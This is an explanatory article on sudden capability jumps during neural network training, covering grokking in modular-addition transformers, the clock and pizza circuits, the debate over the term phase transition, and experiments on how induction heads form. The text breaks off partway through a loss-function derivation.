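# How circuits change when neural networks gain abilities suddenly, and how to detect such changes without knowing what to look for

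## Circuits, checkpoints and what counts as a phase transition

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and on average its performance improves smoothly. But some abilities appear over a short stretch of training, or between one model size and the next. Researchers often call this a phase transition, a term from physics. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, lets them identify the parts responsible for an ability and trace how those parts came to work together. They want to know what changes inside the network when an ability appears suddenly, and whether they can detect such a change without a test built for that ability.

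### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

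The loss measures the model's error. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Loss curves in research papers usually show the average over many tokens.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that any model is a snapshot of a process, but that most studies of models' inner workings look at a single model, often at a single checkpoint. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can repeat a measurement across training and see when something appeared. They can also fork a run, which means restarting it several times from one checkpoint with one factor changed each time, and compare the results.

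A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and sometimes behave differently. Biderman and colleagues point to experiments in which runs near the threshold of an ability fell into separate clusters that generalised in different ways. A sudden jump in a single run may therefore be due to its seed.

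### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

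h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Because the parts only add to the stream, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to a prediction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the stream at the last position starts as an encoding of "is" and has to favour "Paris" by the final layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three short lists of numbers at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the available positions, converts the matches into attention weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current stream. In the example, a head working at "is" might place most of its attention on "France". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They expand the stream into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, apply a nonlinear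 function to them, and add the result back to the stream. Much factual recall, such as linking France to Paris, seems to happen in these layers.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. For example, two attention heads are enough to predict that C comes next in the text A B C A B. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position holding C also records that B came before. An induction head in a later layer matches the current B to that record and copies C.

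Researchers check such an account by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part of the model to see what depends on it. If they set the early head's output to zero and the prediction of C collapses, the model was relying on that head. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a finished model shows which parts the model relies on at that checkpoint, but does not show whether the circuit's formation brought about the ability. Testing that requires intervening during training.

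### Loose and physical senses of "phase transition"

In machine learning, "phase transition" usually refers loosely to a rapid qualitative change in a model's behaviour or internals as training time, model size or some other setting varies. We use the term this way too, except where we specify the physical sense.

Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly. When someone heats water at ordinary pressure, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied. Density can serve as the order parameter, a number that differs between the phases. The density changes little between 20 and 99 degrees Celsius, then falls more than a thousandfold when the water boils at 100 degrees. A transition in which the order parameter jumps like this is first-order. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously but starts changing at a definite point. For example,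 when a piece of hot iron cools below a critical temperature, its magnetisation grows from exactly zero. A crossover may look just as steep in an experiment but has no such singular point, however large the system.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain the difference with a cost function S(m), where m is the order parameter and the system settles at the lowest point. A simple second-order case is

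S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u > 0.

While r is positive, the only minimum is at m = 0. When r turns negative, zero becomes unstable and two new minima appear at m = ±√(−r/u). As r approaches zero from above, the valley around m = 0 flattens and m fluctuates more widely, which warns an observer that the transition is near. In a first-order transition, two valleys exist side by side, and the favoured state switches when the other valley becomes deeper. The old valley can stay stable up to that moment, in which case the order parameter may give no warning. This difference matters more for early detection than the terminology does.

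Strictly speaking, sharp transitions exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system, since every finite system changes smoothly. A steep curve from one network is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test a physicist would ask for on small transformers learning addition modulo a prime p (arithmetic on a clock with p hours). They used p as the system size and the fraction of the addition table in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter measured how strongly the variation in the network's internal activations was concentrated in its five leading directions. They first trained networks from 50 random seeds at each of 13 primes and 10 fractions.

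The change sharpened as p grew. Curves of a fluctuation statistic for different primes crossed near a common fraction, about 0.39 in this sweep and 0.42 in a denser one that went up to p = 397. The largest fluctuations between seeds also kept growing with p, whereas in a crossover they would level off. This growth is decent evidence for a transition, though Bi and colleagues compared it with only one simple levelling-off curve and kept the network's width fixed. They could not determine whether the transition was first- or second-order.

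Theory gives firmer results for simpler models. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that competition between prediction error and model complexity produces a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order one in deeper networks. Lavie and colleagues analysed a single attention layer learning to copy the previous token. With standard (softmax) attention, they found a first-order transition, at roughly 300 training examples in the case they illustrated. With a simplified linear form of attention, they found a second-order transition followed by a crossover. Their control parameter, like Bi and colleagues', is the amount of data. Neither result concerns a jump at a particular step of one training run, which is what most people in the field mean by "phase transition".

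### The dispute over the word

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying networks as developmental biologists study embryos, one structural change at a time. They hypothesized that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to make these transitions "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". Their reasons were that researchers had already found examples, that transitions should show up in measurable quantities, and that the same transitions might recur across networks.

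For theory, they drew on singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights implement the same function. In this theory, the transition occurs in the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given the data. As examples accumulate, the posterior can shift abruptly from a region of simple, less accurate solutions to one of more complex, more accurate solutions. But a training run is a single path through the space of weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this gap, noting that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition of one particle. They still conjectured that most jumps seen in training were transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the same loss landscape governs both training and the posterior.

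The objection came in October 2023, when a commenter on the launch announcement of Timaeus, an organisation set up to pursue the agenda, asked whether anyone had established phase transitions outside toy models. Plenty of larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, which run flat, then steep, then flat again. But a phase transition in the physicist's sense requires a change in the minima of some energy-like quantity, and an S-shaped curve is no evidence of that. The commenter suspected that the curves are S-shaped simply because several parts reduce the loss only in combination. Each part would then help little until the others exist, so progress would be slow at first and then quick.

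Daniel Murfet, the mathematician behind the agenda, answered by distinguishing two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, the training path lingers near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and then comes under the influence of another. In a Bayesian transition, which is first-order in the physicist's sense, the posterior shifts from one such point to another as data accumulates. A dynamical transition may have an underlying Bayesian one. Murfet argued that, with enough data, the main condition for this is that the later point has a higher local learning coefficient, which roughly means that the solution there is more complex. Researchers can estimate this coefficient. Murfet conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

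Four months later Timaeus reported "hidden" transitions in two small transformers, a language model with 3 million parameters (weights) and a 50,000-parameter model that performed linear regression. The changes were consistent with the Bayesian picture but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", and the group began to call them developmental stages instead.

The critic was right about the vocabulary, and changing the name concedes most of the point. The underlying hypothesis could still hold, since structure could form in distinct stages that are not abrupt. But when a stage occupies a large part of training, observers have time to see where it is heading, so the argument that transitions matter because they take people by surprise no longer applies to every stage.

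### Four things that can jump

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying which quantity jumped. It may be a test score, the loss on some examples, the strength of a circuit (measured, for instance, by how much the loss rises when researchers ablate it), or the weights themselves. Any of these can change sharply while another changes smoothly.

A test that gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are correct can make steady improvement look sudden. If the model's chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 0.7 to 0.95, its score rises from about 3% to about 60%. Some researchers explain many reports of "emergent" abilities this way. The average loss, by contrast, can hide a sudden improvement. If a skill affects one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 1, the average falls by 0.004, too little to notice. Thousands of such drops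 at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

A circuit can also develop gradually while a test score changes suddenly. In grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples, the general circuit grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps only late. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which many attention heads each develop slowly but together produce a sharp change. Even a researcher who searches correctly for a single head that jumped will not find one.

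SGD changes the weights in small steps, so they never jump. They can change a lot without affecting behaviour, because many settings of the weights implement the same function. Different attention heads can also carry out the same algorithm at different points in training. It therefore helps to distinguish a behavioural transition, a rapid change in what the model does, from an internal transition, a rapid change in how it computes, since either can happen without the other.

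### Why search for changes nobody has named

Detecting transitions matters for safety because, as johnswentworth argued in a comment on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, things change slowly enough within a phase for an outsider to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at a transition. Barez and colleagues point out that if a hazardous ability can arrive with a little more training or a slightly larger model, tests on an intermediate checkpoint provide little evidence about the finished model. Such tests also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test for, so a search that needs no test in advance is attractive.

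An ability that grows a little every week can end up as harmful as one that appears suddenly, and a detector tuned to sudden change would miss it. Hoogland and colleagues wrote that their programme could fail if only a small share of important structures form in transitions. It could also fail if transitions are so frequent that nobody can sort them, so large that each involves most of the network, or so isolated from one another that studying them never explains the whole network. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, thought the agenda was among the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions deserved the central place, since understanding how networks generalise would matter with or without them.

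Methods for detecting unanticipated abilities need to find slow growth as well as jumps. Regular testing catches slow growth only when a test for the ability exists, so it doesn't justify focusing on sudden change alone. When nobody has thought of the ability, slow growth is as easy to miss as a jump.

Timing is another difficulty. In the comments on the founding post, Murfet called training and test performance lagging indicators and said that estimates of the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition under way earlier. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for such early signals is retrospective, in that researchers study a finished circuit, derive a measure from it, and run that measure back over saved checkpoints. A prospective test, in which they issue the warning before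 anyone knows the outcome, is much harder to pass.

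## Modular addition, a sudden jump whose mechanism has been worked out

The clearest example of a measure derived from a finished circuit comes from transformers that learn modular addition. Researchers can write down the algorithm these networks learn, measure how much of it is present at each checkpoint, and compare that with when the network starts answering correctly. The main experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used tiny networks, but much of the later work on sudden learning builds on them.

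### A delay of a million steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from the examples how the symbols relate. In the best-known run, they trained it on half of the division table, and it answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect, which was the first reported case of grokking.

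The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. When the network learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes tested. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is a problem for later explanations.

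Plots of the weights gave a hint about the mechanism. In networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay on a circle.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle is for. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, to add modulo 113, using strong weight decay (a coefficient of 1). The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step used the whole set, so one step was one epoch (one pass through the data). The network fitted its training examples early but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

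The algorithm uses a few frequencies. For a frequency k and modulus P, let w = 2πk/P, so that each number a corresponds to an angle wa on a circle. The network then does three things.

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point on the circle that represents the sum.
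3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up these scores over all its frequencies.

The second step requires multiplication, which attention performs. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the values they multiply vary as waves of the same frequency, so their products contain the terms used in the identities. The other two heads mostly amplify the waves in the embedding.

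A modulus of 7 makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take 3 + 5, which is 8, or 1 modulo 7. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is where the number 1 sits. The scores for the seven candidates, with one frequency and then with two, are:

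| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.38. Adding the second raises the margin to 1.60, because the two waves both peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A single wave separates the numbers far less well when there are 113 of them on the circle. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The trained network used both of these frequencies, along with 41, 42 and 52.

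Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation against the network's weights and behaviour. Cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 433 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so what their description left out was mostly noise. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

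### Watching the circuit form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they could measure the circuit at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. Restricted loss measures how well the new circuit performs alone. They compute it by breaking the network's outputs into waves and keeping only those at the key frequencies, plus a constant. They compute excluded loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so they largely survive the removal. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

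The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switches from memorising its training examples to calculating the answers, while the two curves most people watch barely move. Test accuracy stays low during this time because the memorising weights still add large, wrong contributions on pairs outside the training set. It jumps when weight decay removes those contributions.

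Part of the internal change is fast. During cleanup, the weights shrink sharply, and the embedding and output weights quickly concentrate on a few frequencies. So the behavioural transition coincides with a fast internal change, but that change is the loss of the old mechanism.

Weight decay drives the middle phase as well as the last. In a run without it, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form at all. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

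### Two circuits in competition

Nanda and colleagues described what happened but could only speculate about why the network abandons a solution that already fits its training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer and tested it. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

L = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger outputs and usually larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. When a memorising and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, the network can reduce L by moving weight to the more efficient one.

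Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than memorising, and takes longer to learn. They built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits and got the same delayed drop in test loss. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When they let both tables grow at the same speed, it fell straight away. The simulation shows that these three properties are enough for grokking, but it does not explain why real generalising circuits develop slowly, which the researchers list as an open question.

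The theory also explains why the amount of training data matters. Each new example adds to what a memorising circuit has to store, but a circuit that adds correctly needs no change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient only when the training set is smaller than some critical size. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, while networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit did not.

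Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first was ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising again, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full addition table, then continued training on subsets of different sizes. Below a threshold size, test accuracy fell from high to near zero. The threshold barely changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted, and they replicated the result on other tasks.

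The second was semi-grokking, where evenly matched circuits coexist and test accuracy rises late and only partway. At least 6 of 200 runs (ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs) ended in this state, one with a test accuracy of 83%.

Ungrokking is the better evidence. The theory implied that it would happen and that its threshold would not depend on weight decay, and ordinary forgetting would not obviously produce a sharp threshold with that property. Semi-grokking was only one of two outcomes the theory allowed, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. Both experiments tested predictions made in advance from a proposed mechanism, but those predictions did not cover when a given run would grok.

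The theory does not explain why the original million-step run grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and speculate that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. That would account for the extreme delay, but they did not test this idea.

### Same score, different circuit

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in all their networks that generalised after training with weight decay. A modest change to the architecture produced a different one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The ordinary transformers added angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. In others, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the heads could no longer multiply.

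These networks averaged the two input points instead. The midpoint of a and b lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence the name pizza. This takes absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. At a single frequency, the score for candidate c is

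clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, a clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs. A pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22, because the midpoint moves towards the centre as the inputs move apart on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, which give low scores to different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in outputs and the clock formula about 75%.

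Zhong and colleagues then blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Every network in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so no test of the networks' answers would have found the switch. Of all the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

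Restricted loss might not have found the switch either. It keeps only waves that depend on a + b, and averaging the pizza formula over all pairs with the same sum turns its extra factor into a constant of about 0.64, leaving a weaker version of the clock formula. By this reasoning, restricted loss would fall as either circuit formed, without distinguishing them.

The two algorithms differ in detail but may be the same at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate forms of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to roughly evenly spaced sets of numbers, and the groups together single out the answer. This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues found, since two networks can share an abstract algorithm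 and still make different mistakes when damaged.

Circuits that use the same algorithm can also differ in size. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to add modulo 31. To count the neurons in use, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², which is 256 if all the sizes are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Ordinary training gave about 154. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first layer received an equally strong learning signal, the count rose to 254. Test accuracy was similar, at 97.6% against 99.8%.

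The spread-out circuits lost less performance when Sager and colleagues deleted random neurons, but networks with compact circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used. Under ordinary training, nearly all of the concentration happened between fitting the training set and generalising. A detector based on concentration would work well there, but would probably miss the same algorithm forming under the modified rule.

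### Revisions to the three phases

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the broad outline of memorisation followed by a slow takeover, but complicates the picture of two separate circuits. It proves that in networks with a single layer of neurons, frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random starting weights largely determine which frequencies the finished circuit uses. Each neuron alone gives a noisy answer, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote.

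In this account, memorisation is already a disturbed version of the same competition. Generalisation follows in two stages, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the waves. The memorising and generalising solutions may therefore develop in the same neurons, which fits less well with Varma and colleagues' description of one circuit replacing another.

The role of weight decay also now looks more complicated. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with many decay strengths. Almost none grokked below a strength of about 0.016, almost all did from about 0.1, and at 10 the attention heads collapsed into identical patterns. This need not contradict the finding that the ungrokking threshold does not depend on decay strength, because Verma's runs had a fixed length and weak decay may have been too slow to produce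 grokking in that time. In longer, 20,000-epoch runs, 4 of 20 networks failed to keep their accuracy, so the state reached after cleanup is not always stable. Verma also discusses work by Yıldırım in which transformers with uniform attention bypassed grokking without any weight decay.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests whether the total size of the weights alone explains grokking. The experiment added a training objective that shapes the network's internal representations, which also made the weights two to three times larger overall. When the researchers imposed the same sequence of weight sizes on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalised, so larger weights alone cannot explain the added objective's effect.

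Grokking also depends on model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, in which the time each takes depends on the model's number of weights.

### How far the account reaches

Few other cases in interpretability give such a complete picture of a network before and after a change. Researchers know the final algorithm, can find traces of it early, and can stop it from forming. But Nanda and colleagues could compute their measures only after training had finished and they had done extensive manual work, since the key frequencies differ from run to run. They mention a variant that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect, but using it still requires knowing that the network uses frequencies. They also could not predict when a run would grok. Five runs finished memorising at about the same epoch and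 then generalised at different times.

Measuring backwards from the finished circuit can also give the wrong date for when a network gained an ability. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths. It did well on the test set after about 1,000 epochs, but the parts in its final circuit did not generalise without the rest of the network until about epoch 3,000. A measure based on that circuit would therefore have dated the change about 2,000 epochs too late. The network first relied on a larger circuit, which a penalty on weight size later trimmed. The extra parts were necessary at epoch 1,000, so the trimming did not remove a separate memorising circuit.

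Avoiding this means using signals that require no knowledge of the circuit, such as the geometric ones in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026).

It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and also eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, so it depends on the training setup as much as on the task. Varma and colleagues note that their sharp transition requires one group of circuits that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. Language models need many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. More efficient circuits might then replace less efficient ones at overlapping times, producing no visible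 jump.

Late improvement can also come from wider use of an existing circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers that learn to combine two facts, as in naming the birthplace of a book's author. The internal route through the intermediate fact (the author) was in place early in training. Test performance rose late, as it does in modular addition, because the network gradually connected more of its memorised facts to that route during the later grokking phase.

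The closest parallel in language-model training is a loss of ability. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports models that learn a rule during pretraining, apply it to new cases where surface patterns favour a different answer, and then lose it. Varma and colleagues caused ungrokking by reducing the size of the training set. In *Natural Ungrokking*, the mix of data stayed the same throughout, so if competition between circuits is responsible, something else must change which circuit prevails.

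## Experiments that alter training to explain how induction heads form

Measures derived from a finished circuit, like those for modular addition, can show when the circuit grew, but not why it grew then. For induction heads, researchers have looked for the cause by changing the training itself. They have altered the architecture, supplied part of the circuit ready-made, and removed the training signal that rewards copying. Induction heads are also closer to practical systems than modular addition is, since they form in language models with billions of parameters.

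### Matching and copying

Of the two heads that let a model continue A B C A B with C, the early one is called a previous-token head. Its queries and keys match neighbouring positions, whatever tokens these hold, and its values carry the identity of each token one place forward. Afterwards the positions hold the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
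| Record of the token before | none | A | B | C | A |

At position 5, the induction head forms its query from the current token, B, and its keys from the records, so the query matches only the key at position 3. The value at position 3 comes from the token C, and adding that value to the stream raises the probability of C.

An attention head scores a pair of positions using only the information at those two positions. Without the record, position 3 would have no information about the B before it, so the query would have nothing to match. The circuit therefore normally needs two layers of attention.

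### The first evidence

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked this circuit to a sudden gain in models' in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to improve later predictions without any change to the weights. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A larger drop in loss between the two positions means that the model benefits more from the extra context.

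In models with more than one layer, the gap rose from below 0.15 early in training to about 0.4 soon afterwards. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or somewhat earlier in the small models, and induction heads formed in the same window. The average loss curve also showed a small bump, the only one in the run. Because the loss is averaged over so many tokens, the model's behaviour must have changed widely to produce a visible bump.

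The changes on individual tokens looked like copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All of this is correlation, and Olsson and colleagues named a plausible confounder. At that point in training, the models might be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could implement the circuit. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key one place earlier:

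new key at j = s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j−1).

The model learns a separate mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key at C can then contain information about B without help from an earlier head. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, but those with smeared keys did, and two-layer models with smeared keys made the jump earlier than usual. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so the confounder cannot explain its jump. The confounder could still account for part of the change in large models.

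Olsson and colleagues also carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence weakens as the models grow:

| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute | Evidence that they supply most in-context learning |
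|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Moderate, causal |
| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | Moderate, from correlation and known mechanism | Moderate, from correlation |

The broad hypothesis that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models rested on extrapolation. Some heads in the largest model met the strict copying test and also handled looser matches. One attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. But a few examples are not enough to determine how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

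### Holding part of the circuit fixed

Smeared keys make the induction circuit easier to form, but they do not explain why it forms abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit's parts separately during training, an idea they borrowed from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on and off.

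The transformers trained in these experiments had two attention layers, with eight heads in each, and no MLPs. Each example showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The standard version of the task used 50 characters and 5 labels. Each character's label changed at random between examples, so the network had to read it from the context rather than memorise it.

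The loss first settled at about 0.69, the value for guessing evenly between the two labels in the context. After a while it fell suddenly, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. Induction heads formed during the fall, and the network also handled characters it had never seen.

To find the cause of the plateau, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrite some of the network's activations with ideal values and let gradient descent train the rest of the network. To clamp the matching, for example, they force an induction head to put all its attention on the correct label, so the network only has to learn to copy that label to the output. Copying weights from a trained network is not equivalent, because two networks can store the same record in different directions of the residual stream. A second layer learned much faster when the first layer's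 weights came from a run with the same initialization as its own.

They applied the clamps to networks with one active head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | The record, matching and copying | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
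| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues use these curves to divide the circuit into three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and records it, the second matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. The evidence for the previous-token subcircuit is less complete, because none of the clamping experiments left it as the only part to learn.

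The division also explained changes in timing. The jump came later when the data had more characters or more labels, and the overall loss curve looked similar in both cases. The clamped runs showed that more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, and that more labels did the reverse. The main division held across five random starting points. Because the clamped networks learn quickly, Singh and colleagues suggest using them to predict how a change in the data would shift the jump in a full run. They did not test this on a case whose outcome was still unknown.

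### How smooth parts produce a jump

Suppose an ability needs three parts that each improve steadily from 0 to 1, and its strength is their product. When each part is at 0.5, the ability is only at 0.125. When each is at 0.8, the ability is at 0.51, so nearly half of it develops in the last fifth of the process. Someone who measured only the ability would see little change for a long time and then a rapid rise.

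Gradient descent makes the rise much sharper. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three vectors. Reduced to single numbers a, b and c, each with a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)².

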